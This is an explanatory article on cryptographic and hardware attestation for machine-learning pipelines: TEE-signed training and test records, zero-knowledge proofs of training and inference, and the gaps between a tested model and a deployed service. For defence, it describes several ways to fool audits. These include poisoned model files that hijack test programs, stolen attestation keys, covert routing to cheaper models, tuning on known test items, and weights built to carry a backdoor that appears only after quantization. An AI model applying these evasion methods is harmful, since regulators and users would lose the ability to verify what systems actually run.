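Language models need far more data than fits in protected memory, so training programs usually leave the data on disk and fetch records in random order. The disk belongs to the host. If the virtual machine hashed the whole file first and trained on it afterwards, the host could swap records in between. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment the program reads it. An ordinary running hash would come out differently for every order, so Chantasantitam and colleagues multiply the hashes together:

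F(D) = h(d₁‖1) × h(d₂‖2) × … × h(dₙ‖n) mod q

Here dᵢ is record number i, and q is a large prime. Suppose q is 101 and three records have the hashes 7, 11 and 13. Their product is 1,001, which leaves a remainder of 92 when divided by 101. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so the fingerprint is 92 however the program shuffles the records. If the host replaces the third record with one whose hash is 17, the product becomes 1,309 and the fingerprint becomes 97.

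With such a small prime, a cheat could easily find substitutes. For example, replacing 11 and 13 with 6 and 7 gives 294, which also leaves a remainder of 92. PAL\*M uses a prime of 2,048 bits, which is more than 600 digits long. The difficulty of finding substitutes then depends on the discrete logarithm problem, and no publicly known method solves that problem efficiently at that size on ordinary computers.

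Each hash includes a record number so that the host can't swap two records undetected. Suppose the host supplies record 3 when the program requests record 2, and record 2 when it requests record 3. Without the numbers, the product of the hashes would stay the same. With them, the program hashes record 3 together with a 2, and the fingerprint changes. Detecting the swap matters because the order in which a model sees its data can affect how fair it turns out to be.

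The method assumes that the program reads every record exactly once. In the small example, a second pass would multiply 92 by itself and change the fingerprint to 81. A lender that makes many passes over its data could restart the fingerprint for each pass. Loading all 100,000 records into protected memory and computing an ordinary hash of the file once would be simpler.

### PAL\*M's results

Chantasantitam and colleagues report overheads below 11% for common operations, though two of their own results, for a test and a chat session with the largest model, are slightly higher, at 11.2% and 11.4%. Two operations on datasets kept on disk had much larger overheads: 38% for preparing text and 43% for working out how an attribute is distributed. These are shares of the total time, including the time spent on the records. Compared with the time the work took without records, the increases are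 larger:

| Operation, with data on disk | Model | Without records | With records | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of an attribute | none | 332 minutes | 577 minutes | 74% |
| Preparing text | none | 236 seconds | 379 seconds | 60% |
| Training from scratch | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 401 minutes | 425 minutes | 6% |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 258 minutes | 262 minutes | 1.4% |
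| Multiple-choice test | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes | 13% |
| Chat session of 50 questions | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 227 seconds | 256 seconds | 13% |
| Single answer | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 15 seconds | 43 seconds | 198% |

The fingerprint adds about 2.5 milliseconds per record, whatever the program does with the record. That is small compared with the 43 milliseconds it takes to train GPT-2 on one piece of text, but large for counting an attribute, which takes less than 4 milliseconds. When the data fitted in protected memory, the overhead for the two dataset operations fell to 0.02% and 0.4%, so the lender would hardly notice it. A developer with a huge dataset has to do this work only once for each version of the data. A different fingerprint, based on elliptic curves, cut the hashing time by 47% in one test. But its running time varied with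 the data, which could leak information, so Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend it only for public datasets.

The single answer took much longer because the virtual machine first had to hash all the model's weights. In a chat session, it hashes them once for the whole conversation.

The team trained only one model in these tests from scratch, the 2019 model GPT-2. They only fine-tuned the larger ones, with 3.8, 4 and 8 billion weights, using the lightweight LoRA method. All the work ran on one GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur put the limit at eight GPUs per protected virtual machine, so the 16,384 GPUs that trained the largest Llama 3.1 model would need 2,048 virtual machines, each with its own quote. The fingerprints of separate parts of a dataset can be multiplied into a fingerprint of the whole, but Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across many machines, including how to handle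 corrupt ones, to future work.

The hardware is on the market, and Google's and Microsoft's cloud services support GPUs with TEEs. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks the evidence from a protected virtual machine and one or more NVIDIA GPUs together. A regulator could use this service instead of writing its own software, but would then rely on Intel both to make the processor and to check the quote.

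### After start-up

The measurement in a quote covers a program as it was when it started and gives no evidence of what happened to it later. Some common model file formats can carry instructions that run as soon as a program loads the file. A dishonest lender could hide such instructions in its model file to take over the testing program and make it report 81%. The measurement would still be correct, because the hardware took it before the program opened the file.

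*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) lists such files and flaws in PyTorch and TensorFlow among the known weak points of machine learning software. Chantasantitam and colleagues also worry about companies that keep a large and a small model in the same virtual machine. An attacker who tampered with the program that assigns queries might send a customer's query to the small model, and the start-up measurement would be the same whichever model answered.

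Their system, EVOLVE, published in November 2026, adds evidence of what ran after start-up. Before the program goes into use, a modified compiler rewrites it so that most changes to memory have to pass through a monitor. So do calls to other parts of the program if their destination isn't fixed in advance. The monitor sits in the virtual machine's firmware, the basic software that starts it up. When a query arrives, the monitor stores the input and marks the code of the requested model as the only code allowed to write the output. It also keeps four flags:

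- The requested operation began.
- It finished.
- No code made a forbidden change to memory.
- No code made a forbidden call.

The hardware signs the input, the output and the flags together, and the regulator accepts the output only if all four flags are 1. If the small model's code tried to write the answer to a query meant for the large model, the monitor would block the write and set the third flag to 0.

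Chantasantitam and colleagues tested EVOLVE on small classifiers, none larger than 30 megabytes. Answering a query took 1.07 times as long on average for models built from decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. In the worst case, it took 3.73 times as long. Each monitored change to memory adds about half a microsecond, and the neural networks make more of these changes relative to the amount of calculation they do. The largest increase for any model was less than 2 milliseconds per query, which a lender would barely notice.

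The monitor checks for tampering with the input, the output and its own records, and for calls into the wrong model's code. The forbidden actions don't include overwriting a model's weights, although the paper mentions that danger, so a bug that overwrites them might leave all four flags at 1. Chantasantitam and colleagues proved that the monitor's checking functions meet their specifications, but didn't verify the whole monitor.

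EVOLVE also can't yet protect language models of the kind used with PAL\*M. It runs programs directly on the firmware, without an operating system, but NVIDIA's drivers need one. The monitor can't detect changes that a GPU makes to its own memory, either. For now, a lender with a small model could have evidence of what happened after start-up, but the developer of a large model would have to rely on the start-up measurement and well-written software.

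### When the prover owns the machine

PAL\*M and EVOLVE both exclude physical attacks, and Laminator relies on the chip maker to keep the signing key safe. Chip makers sell TEEs for cloud computing, where a customer rents a computer and wants to keep the cloud company's software and staff out of its data. Excluding physical attacks suits that business because the cloud company guards its buildings and would lose customers if it opened up their machines. But a lender that has to convince a regulator may own the computer, can open it in private, and gains if a false record passes.

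The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that researchers with physical access to fully updated servers had extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's TEEs, in some cases including attestation keys that they could use to fake a valid attestation. In its reply, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations.

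Nertney and Mandakolathur had set out NVIDIA's position two months earlier. They list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal and exclude "sophisticated" ones, but don't define the boundary between the two. They note that in eight-GPU machines of the H100's generation, data travel between the GPUs unencrypted. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt that traffic.

Chip makers fix flaws that they consider in scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes one that an administrator could exploit through software, and the company has issued or scheduled fixes. Chip makers sometimes address attacks they consider out of scope too. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one that requires physical access, and AMD began releasing mitigations for it in December 2025. A regulator can't count on such mitigations, however, and should probably treat a quote from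 a machine in the lender's own building as weaker evidence than the same quote from a machine the lender can't reach.

Requiring the lender to train in an outside data centre isn't enough by itself, because a quote shows that a key certified by Intel signed it, but not where the processor was. A lender that had extracted a key from a server in its basement could sign false records and say that they came from the data centre. The regulator would also have to accept quotes only from processors that the data centre's operator had registered and kept under guard, which would make the operator another party that the regulator has to trust.

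Chip makers can also cancel a key once they know it has leaked. The researchers had built an automated tool that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key, and in November 2025 Intel updated its revocation lists so that verifiers would reject them. Intel asked verifiers to download the new lists, because software using an old copy would still accept the fakes. Intel was able to respond because the researchers had made their findings public. A lender that secretly used a stolen key a few times a year would give Intel little reason to revoke it.

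### The mathematics behind the signatures

A forger who could compute valid signatures without the secret key wouldn't need to touch the machine. Intel's attestation keys use ECDSA, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves, which is secure only as long as nobody can work out the secret key from the public one. The records also depend on sound hash functions.

A large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to work out an ECDSA secret key from the public key. Newer signature schemes are designed to withstand quantum computers, but they protect only the records signed with them.

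A regulator can ask chip makers which algorithms their attestation keys use and how they would replace them. Replacement may be slow, since a software update can't change a key fused into a GPU. If a key leaks or its algorithm fails, records already signed also become doubtful, because a forger can put any date on a false record. The regulator then couldn't tell an honest lender's two-year-old training record from a forgery made yesterday. The lender can protect itself by filing each record with the regulator on the day of signing, or by publishing it in a log that nobody can alter, an option that Chantasantitam and colleagues mention for PAL\*M.

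## How is a test result tied to the model that people use?

A signed record or a proof can establish that a particular set of weights scored 81% on a particular test. Loan applicants may still get worse decisions than that score suggests if the lender deployed a different model from the one it tested, or tuned its model to test questions it knew in advance.

Suppose the lender's model is right about 70% of new applicants, and the lender obtains half the test records beforehand. If the lender trains the model to get all of those right, the model will score 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 70% = 85%, and the signed record of that score will be genuine.

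### Fixing the model before choosing the questions

A regulator can prevent last-minute tuning with a procedure called commit-then-challenge. The lender publishes a commitment to its weights before the regulator chooses the test records, and must then show that the score came from those weights.

Committing to a model before the test doesn't help if the lender can guess the questions. A developer may have trained on an entire public benchmark long before it committed, so the questions have to be new or secret. A regulator of lenders can get new questions by taking the commitment today and testing the model a year later on loans made in the meantime. Nobody can have known the outcomes of those loans in advance, but the result comes a year late. The regulator also has to count the commitments, or a lender could commit to 27 models and report only the best score.

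Liang and colleagues combine this order with a zero-knowledge proof, so that the auditor never sees the weights. Their system, zkLLMPoT, dates from October 2026 and works as follows:

1. The auditor decides how to score the model and which range of scores counts as a pass.
2. The developer turns the architecture and the scoring rule into a fixed public calculation, and commits to the weights θ.
3. The auditor picks the test texts S and sends them to the developer.
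4. The developer runs the model on S, commits to the output of every layer, and commits to the resulting score v.
5. The developer proves that v = L(f(θ, S)), where f is the model's calculation and L is the scoring rule.
6. The auditor accepts if the proof is valid and v is in the agreed range.

The usual score is the model's loss on the texts. For a fairness test, the score can be the difference in loss between texts about two groups. For a safety test, it can be the loss on a set of refusals, which is low if the model assigns them a high probability. In these tests the model only assigns probabilities to text that the auditor supplies and doesn't write answers, so it could assign a fairly high probability to a sample refusal and still produce something harmful when a user asks.

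Liang and colleagues report that, on one GPU, a proof for one text of 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The auditor can check a proof in under half a second. The developer also has to commit to the weights once per model, which takes 138 to 206 seconds for the four smaller models and would take about half an hour for the largest at the same rate. Proving 500 such texts one at a time would take 6 to 8 hours for the smaller models and about 18 hours for the largest.

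A complete test might take longer than this estimate. The team timed the main operations separately, on made-up numbers of the right dimensions, and added up the results, but didn't time a proof of a real model's score from start to finish. The GPU also has to be free of other work, since sharing it made the same job up to 70 times slower.

The proof covers a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, so a developer that deploys the original weights has proved the score of a slightly different model. The proof also covers only an outcome of training, although "PoT" stands for "proof of training". A developer that stole its weights from a competitor would pass as easily as one that trained them.

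### A secret test on a secret model

With zkLLMPoT, the developer sees the test texts, so the auditor can safely use each set only once. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) keep both the test and the model secret by running the test on the model inside a TEE. The model's provider and the auditor don't have to trust each other or the operator of the computer, but both must trust the maker of the TEE.

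The auditor and the regulator first agree on a test program and a dataset. A trusted execution environment (TEE) then starts up, creates an encryption key pair and signs a record showing which software it is running. The provider and the auditor each check that record before encrypting their files with a key that only the TEE can recover. The TEE runs the test program in a sandbox, which prevents the test program and the model's code from tampering with the measurements. It releases only one overall result and a signed record of the hashes of the model, the test program and the dataset. This signed record goes into a public log.

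If the full model is too large for the TEE, the provider can have the TEE quantize it first. The TEE signs a second record linking the full model's hash to the quantized model's hash. The provider can then deploy the full model and offer the quantized model's score as an approximation.

Schnabl and colleagues needed this extra step for their prototype. It ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, and tested a version of Llama 3.1 that has 8 billion weights stored in 4 bits each. They asked 500 questions from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), XSum (summarising news articles) and ToxicChat (provoking toxic replies). For comparison, they ran the same small model on ordinary processors and the 16-bit original on a GPU:

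| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

By the prices in the table, inference in the prototype's enclave costs about 48 times as much as on the GPU. The paper's figure for the prototype, 21.7 times, is the ratio for the four-core processor without an enclave. The enclave is also about 110 times slower than the GPU, so 500 answers of 100 tokens each would take seven and a half hours instead of four minutes.

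Schnabl and colleagues expect a protected GPU to reduce the overhead to about five times. Chantasantitam and colleagues' tests on a protected GPU suggest that the signed records account for little of that overhead.

The small model's accuracy was 7.5 percentage points lower than the original's, partly because of its lower numerical precision and partly because it ran with a shorter context. A signed record that one model was made from the other therefore doesn't establish that they perform alike. The small model's own score also ranged from 48.6% to 52.6% across three machines, because it chose its words partly at random. A regulator with a pass mark of 50% would have accepted two of these runs and rejected the third. A provider might therefore repeat the test until it passed, unless the regulator fixed the number of runs in advance.

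The prototype also relies heavily on Amazon, which both runs the computers and vouches for what they ran. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, points out that Amazon's Nitro Enclaves depend on the hypervisor, the software that divides one computer among several customers, while TEEs such as Intel's are designed to withstand a hostile hypervisor. A provider could run the test on TEEs from several makers, so that a forger would have to break all of them to fake every record. But this would put the model and the test questions at greater risk, because breaking any one TEE would expose both.

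### From the tested weights to a later answer

Once the score is in the log, a user still needs to know that an answer came from the tested model. In the last step of Schnabl and colleagues' design, the provider loads its model into another TEE, which runs it only if its hash matches the one in the test record. The user sends an encrypted question and receives the answer with a signed record of the model, question, answer and test score. If the model gives a dangerous answer, the user can take that record to the regulator as evidence that the test missed something.

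A refused loan applicant would also want to know whether the model saw her application as she submitted it. The lender's software might drop a field or fill in a missing income before passing the application on. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a record for a similar case, in which a public agency scores grant proposals with a language model. The record contains hashes of the original file and of the cleaned-up version that the model received, a measurement of the model and the scoring rules, and the output. An appeal board with the original file could repeat the cleaning and check whether the result matches the recorded hash.

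A provider can avoid relying on a chip maker by attaching a cryptographic proof of inference to each answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a scheme in which the provider commits to a model once, then proves that each response came from it. The company's prototype, FlashProve, handles mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which use only some of their weights for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the prototype's overhead as 70 to 95 times.

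By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token of an answer. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), published the same month, describes a system that covers the whole answer, including the random choices between words and where the answer stops. If the proof left out the stopping point, a provider could save money by cutting answers short, and the proof would still pass because the shortened text would match what the model would have written up to that point. The user supplies a random number that helps determine the word choices, so the provider can't just pick random numbers that suit it.

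Solberg tested Sable on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights. Proving a 4,096-token sequence, including both question and answer, took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost about 6.4 cents at public prices. Across the tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof is 134.8 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

A user doesn't need a proof of every answer. Suppose the provider substitutes a cheaper model for a share s of its answers, and the user asks for proofs of k answers picked at random after receiving them. The chance of catching at least one substitution is

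1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If s is 5%, 59 proofs give a 95% chance of catching the provider and would cost about $3.80. The user has to treat a missing proof as a failure, because otherwise a provider that cheated could claim a technical fault. An honest provider sometimes can't produce a proof, because Sable's calculation breaks down if an intermediate number grows too large. Since the weights are public, the user can run the model and check whether this happened.

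Sable works only for models with public weights, because its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and anyone who collected about 19,000 proofs could work out all the weights. An auditor with a suitable GPU could check an open model's answer by running the model again, which takes far less work than a proof. The proof is useful mainly to people who lack such hardware, or who want to check an answer years later without keeping a copy of the model.

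The provider also has to serve a version of the model that calculates only in whole numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, this version's most likely next token matched the original's only 86.3% of the time, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. The gap was smaller on tests of two newer Qwen models, at most 1.7 percentage points. A score for the original model therefore doesn't apply to the answers that Sable proves, so an auditor would have to test the whole-number version.

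Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to remove this mismatch by checking the ordinary rounded calculation within a tolerance. The proof covers random samples of the computation behind an answer. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song argues that this is enough to catch the usual ways of saving money, because a provider that sends a question to a cheaper model gets nearly all of the computation wrong. Lowering the share that could go undetected from a half to a tenth would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

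### Same weights, different service

People use a service, and the weights are only one part of it. Willison reports that in August 2025 Anthropic botched an upgrade of the software that runs its models, and some users of Claude Opus 4.1 received worse answers for 56.5 hours. Anthropic has said it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number, so a hash of the weights would presumably have stayed the same. A signed record would have revealed the change only if it also covered the software.

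The system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider puts before each conversation, can also change without affecting the weights. Anthropic's *System Prompts* explains that the company periodically updates the prompt for its website and mobile apps, but that these updates do not apply to the programming interface (API) that other companies' software uses. An auditor who tested Claude through the API would therefore test it under different instructions from those app users get. The app's prompt also includes the current date, so its hash would change even when the instructions didn't. A useful record would hash the fixed template and list the date separately.

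Providers often keep their system prompts secret. To check a proof, a Sable user needs to see the full text that went into the model, so a proof that involves a hidden prompt fails. In Song's design, the provider commits to the hidden prompt along with the weights. The user can then tell that the prompt hasn't changed since the commitment, but not what it contains.

Many services also have filters, which are separate programs or models that block dangerous questions and answers. If an auditor tests a model with its filter on and the provider later loosens the filter, the test result no longer applies to the service, even though the model still matches its record. The first version of Song's system doesn't cover filters that are themselves models, so the provider would have to commit to each of them separately.

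A published score can also mislead when a router decides which of several models answers each question. Suppose a provider publishes a score of 90% for its large model but sends 30% of questions to a small one that scores 70%. If the two models receive equally hard questions, users get correct answers 84% of the time. The published score would be too high for the service as a whole, even if every signed record were accurate and users could check the model's hash to see which model had answered.

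| Change after the test | Does the hash of the answering model's weights change? | What a record needs to reveal the change |
|---|---|---|
| New or quantized weights under the old name | Yes | The hash of the weights |
| Different serving software | No | The hash of the program |
| New system prompt | No | The hash of the prompt template |
| Looser filter | No | The hashes of the filter and its settings |
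| Some questions sent to a smaller model | Yes, for those answers | The model's hash in every answer's record |
| An old answer reused to save computing | No | A fresh random number from the user |

A provider could commit to all of these parts together and have the auditor test the combination. Any change, even fixing a typo in the prompt, would then produce a new hash that matches no existing test. Someone has to decide which changes need a new test, and comparing hashes doesn't help because a trivial change alters the hash as completely as a dangerous one.

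Outsiders also can't tell what a secret program does from its hash. Imamura proposes having one TEE build the program from its source code while another runs automated checks on the same code. Each TEE signs a record containing the source code's hash, so a user can conclude, without seeing the code, that the running program was built from code that passed the checks. A provider could use this method for its serving software or filter. The prototype ran a standard security scanner on a Python program, which is much easier than judging whether a filter blocks the right questions.

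Imamura also warns that a developer could run many checks and show only the favourable ones. The regulator can prevent this by specifying in advance which checks it wants and with what settings.

### A true score on a poor test

Even if every link holds, the record shows only that this model got this score on this test. No signature or proof can show whether the test measures what the regulator cares about. Bicakci makes the same distinction for grant proposals, where attestation can show that the agency used the right model and rules on an unaltered proposal, but not that the model judged it well.

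In the toxicity test in *Attestable Audits*, the small model gave toxic replies to 12 of 500 prompts, or 2.4%. Only 1.78% of the prompts, about nine, were jailbreak attempts, in which a user tries to trick the model into ignoring its safety training. Even if the model had refused all nine, that would be weak evidence that it resists jailbreaks, because a model that gives in to 28% of such attempts would still refuse nine in a row about one time in twenty. A TEE could sign the 2.4% figure without any error, and the regulator would still know almost nothing about how the model responds to a determined attacker.

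Secrecy makes it harder to notice such problems. Any researcher can read a public benchmark's questions and complain that they are too easy or have wrong answers. In a confidential audit, only the auditor and the regulator see the questions, so everyone else has to trust that those two chose well. They could publish old questions after replacing them, which would let outsiders judge the quality of past tests without helping developers prepare for the next one.

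The lender's 81% has a similar weakness. The model was tested on past loans with known outcomes, and nobody knows whether the applicants the lender refused would have repaid. The score may therefore be accurate for the kind of borrower the lender already accepts but much too high for other applicants, whom the model also has to judge. Waiting a year for new loans wouldn't solve this, since the lender would again choose who got them. To measure the model's accuracy on all applicants, the lender would have to lend to some people it would normally refuse and record how many repaid.

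## What does an attestation leave unproved?

The lender can now give its regulator a signed record for each of its claims. Every record covers a single step, so the regulator has to join them by comparing hashes. The hashes in this table have two characters to keep the example readable, while real ones often have 64:

| Record | Signer | What it ties together | What the lender could do without it |
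|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset certificate | Data broker | File A1; where its records came from | Invent or alter the records |
| Proportion | Protected hardware | File A1; 48% women | Report 48% when the share in A1 is 30% |
| Training | Protected hardware | File A1; recipe B2; model C3 | Train C3 on a different file |
| Test certificate | Independent body | File D4; its suitability as a test | Test the model on easy cases |
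| Accuracy | Protected hardware | Model C3; file D4; 81% | Report 81% for a model that scores 65% |
| Decision | Protected hardware | Model C3; application E5; refusal | Use a different model on applicants |

A regulator investigating a refused application would start at the bottom. The decision record and the accuracy record both contain C3, so the model that refused the applicant is the one that scored 81%. The training record links C3 to file A1, and the two records above it give the file's origin and the share of women in it. Duddu and colleagues designed their records to support this kind of conclusion.

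If one record is missing, the others can prove almost nothing. Without the training record, there would be no evidence connecting the genuine count for A1 to the genuine score for C3, and the lender could have bought A1 just to have it counted.

The full set of records can still mislead a regulator. A1 and D4 have different hashes, but that shows only that the files differ somewhere. If half of the test entries were also in the training file, the hashes would still differ and the score would be too high. To rule this out, the regulator needs another record, from a program that searches both files for shared entries.

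The regulator also has to know exactly what each program does. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 records have a blank sex field and that the counting program skips them. If 43,200 of the other 90,000 are women's, the program will report 48%. But those 43,200 records are only 43.2% of the whole file, below the regulator's minimum of 45%. Duddu and colleagues give a similar warning about differential privacy. A record can show that a developer ran a training program meant to protect privacy, but not that the program protects it as it should.

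### Files that change between records

Hashes match only if the file that comes out of one step is exactly the file that goes into the next. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) reviews cryptographic proofs for every stage from raw data to the model's answers, and finds that nobody had yet connected them all. One of the main gaps was in preparing raw data for training. Chantasantitam and colleagues have since defined a hardware-signed record for that stage and chained it to the records for fine-tuning and for individual answers.

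Many people who run language models on their own computers use quantized versions that were made after training, usually by somebody other than the developer. The developer's signature covers the original weights, not the file these people run. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories of such files in the popular GGUF format. For all 198, by their criteria, the published information was not enough for an outsider to repeat the quantization and get the same file.

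The original weights and other main inputs were available for 148 of the repositories, but none recorded the build environment, such as the compiler settings of the quantization program, which affect how it rounds numbers. GGUF has no field for this information, so the gap is due as much to the format as to the publishers. Better records could largely solve the problem. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild files from four repositories and, using only the published information, could not reproduce any of the files of one common 4-bit type. After they supplied a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each part of the network, seven of eight files matched bit for bit.

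Whoever quantizes a model could sign the result, but the signature would be equally valid on a file with a backdoor. Repeating the quantization would expose a backdoor added during quantization, because an honest run would give a different file. It wouldn't expose tampering with the original weights. An attacker can, for instance, design weights that behave well until somebody quantizes them. Every hash would then match, and testing the original model wouldn't reveal the tampering.

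### Are the records in the first file true?

A hash can show that nobody has changed A1 since the broker signed it, but not that the records were true at that time, that they carried the right labels, or that the broker obtained them lawfully.

Suppose the lender compiles the file itself, and 30,000 of its 100,000 records are women's. If it changes the sex field on 18,000 of the men's records, the women's share rises to 48%. The protected hardware would count the altered file, train on it and sign for it without error. The lender could also reach 48% without any false entries by adding about 34,600 duplicates of women's records. The claim that 48% of the records are women's would then be true, although the file would describe no more women than before.

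Technical papers usually exclude this kind of fraud. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how well a model is likely to cope with new data, and a developer can prove the result in zero knowledge. The proof took 89 minutes for an image classifier whose training would take an estimated 13.5 years to prove step by step. But the paper assumes that somebody has authenticated the training data. Its threat model, the set of attacks the method is meant to withstand, excludes developers who freely choose or forge their dataset. The paper notes that earlier work on proofs of training makes the same assumption, and suggests outside authentication, trusted data sources or additional proofs as remedies.

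Researchers can reasonably make this assumption to study one problem at a time. But a regulator who makes it ignores the easiest fraud, since editing a spreadsheet column takes far less skill than forging a training record.

Data suppliers can close part of this gap by signing the datasets they sell. In *Sentry* (2025), each supplier signs a fingerprint of its dataset, and the training software recomputes the fingerprints as it loads the data, even if it shuffles records from several suppliers. A supplier can easily update its fingerprint when it removes a record, such as when a borrower withdraws consent. With these signatures, the lender can't alter the broker's records without the regulator noticing. The regulator still has to trust the broker, which may have little reason to falsify data for one client but a strong reason to do so if it advertises its datasets as compliant.

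If the records come from the lender's own loans, there is no supplier to sign them. A certifier could instead pick records at random from the committed file and contact the borrowers, which could reveal alterations that no hash or zero-knowledge proof can detect. If the lender had altered 18% of the records, a sample of 16 would have a 96% chance of including at least one altered record. One wrong entry might be a clerical mistake, so the certifier would want a larger sample, perhaps a few dozen records, before alleging fraud.

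### Credentials for datasets

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has a standard for attaching signed information about origin to photographs and other media. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends these credentials to datasets and models. A dataset's credential can list separate hashes for the training, test and evaluation portions, and each item can have its own credential. A fine-tuned model's credential lists the base model and the added data as "ingredients". A credential can also state whether the owner allows others to train on the material, which can help a regulator check a developer's claim that it respected refusals.

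Comparing the three portions with one another can show that they are alike, but not that they represent the real world. If the lender took all three from the same skewed file, they will all be skewed in the same way. C2PA suggests that people could analyse the portions statistically to prove that they are representative, but the regulator also needs figures from outside the dataset, such as a national survey of borrowers.

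For photographs, the chain can begin inside the camera, which signs each picture as it takes it. Balan and colleagues point out that a cropped or resized picture no longer matches that signature. Editing software can sign the new version, but then the verifier has to trust the software. A zero-knowledge proof can instead show that the edited picture came from a signed original. An early system needed about five minutes to prove this for an image of 128 by 128 pixels, and a later one was about 100 times faster. Loan records have no equivalent of the camera. A bank's computer could sign every entry as a clerk types it, but the income the clerk typed could still be wrong.

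### Signing models like software

Programmers have been signing software for years, and they now apply the same tools to models. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* gives claims a common form with three parts: a subject (a file identified by its hash), a predicate type (the kind of claim) and a predicate (the claim itself). For the lender, the subject could be model C3 and the predicate "81% accurate on D4". SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a security framework for software suppliers, describes the signed envelope around such a statement. in-toto can also check who carried out each step and in what order, according to *Atlas* (2025), which builds on it to track models from data to deployment.

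Sigstore provides the signatures, ties them to an identity the signer already has, such as an account with a known provider, and records them in a public log. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool that signs models of any size or format, with Sigstore or with ordinary keys. NVIDIA now signs every version of the models in its own catalogue. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has tried automatic signing with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, so that authors don't have to change how they upload.

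To check a model's signature, the user has to supply the identity they expect, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. This check would have exposed PoisonGPT, an altered model published under the name "EleuterAI", to users who asked for EleutherAI's signature. But the impostor could have provided a valid signature to anyone who had already mistaken "EleuterAI" for the real name.

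A signature therefore identifies who made a claim but doesn't make the claim true. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, add that a signature doesn't show that the signer included every relevant fact or prevent anyone from deleting the signed record. They work for JFrog, a software company, and write about records of AI agents' actions, but both points apply to any signed statement. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) likewise warns against automatically treating signed records of origin as proof that a system meets its requirements.

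Protected hardware can produce a statement by counting the women in A1, or an employee can type "48%" and sign it with the company's key. The two statements look much the same because they share a format, but the employee's is only a self-attestation. The regulator therefore has to find out who controls the signing key and what has to happen before it signs anything.

### A gate for models

In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan and colleagues propose a checkpoint, which they call a promotion gate, that a model has to pass before a company fine-tunes or deploys it. The gate works as follows:

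1. It checks the file format and rejects formats that can run hidden code when a program loads them.
2. It verifies signatures and in-toto statements, if the model has any.
3. It scans the software packages and files for malicious code.
4. It can also take in results from security tools that watched the model's code run, such as unexpected attempts to reach the internet.
5. It allows the model, blocks it or puts it in quarantine, and keeps a record of the reasons.

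The developer also has to declare whether the model comes with its own code, what scans and tests found, and which permissions the model needs. In the paper's example, a downloaded model has no signature and comes in an unsafe format, so the gate quarantines it until somebody repackages it or supplies evidence of its origin.

Tan and colleagues report no measurements. They plan to try the gate on compromised software packages, malicious files from Hugging Face and models with backdoors, and would measure the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. They also plan to count false alarms on harmless models, which will matter just as much, because a gate that quarantined every unsigned model could score well on the first measure without recognising any attack. For most claims about training, the gate could confirm only that someone had signed the claim and that it referred to the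 right file.

### Training that the records leave out

The lender's chain covers only the training that the lender chose to record. If other data reached the model through an unrecorded route, a false claim to have used only A1 could go undetected.

Starting weights are one such route. The training record that Duddu and colleagues define contains hashes of the data, architecture, settings and finished model, but not of any starting weights, so the regulator relies on the approved program to start from random weights. If the program accepted weights from the lender, the lender could train a model elsewhere on stolen records, then bring it in for a short final run on A1 and get a genuine record of that run.

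Fine-tuning a model after the recorded run changes its hash, so a regulator that requires matching hashes would notice. Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter could go undetected, because the adapter is a separate file of added weights that a program can load without changing the original model. The record that Chantasantitam and colleagues define for a single answer has entries for the model and the tokenizer but none for an adapter, so the approved program has to hash the adapter as part of the model or refuse to load one. C2PA recommends giving an adapter its own credential, which lists the base model and the fine-tuning data.

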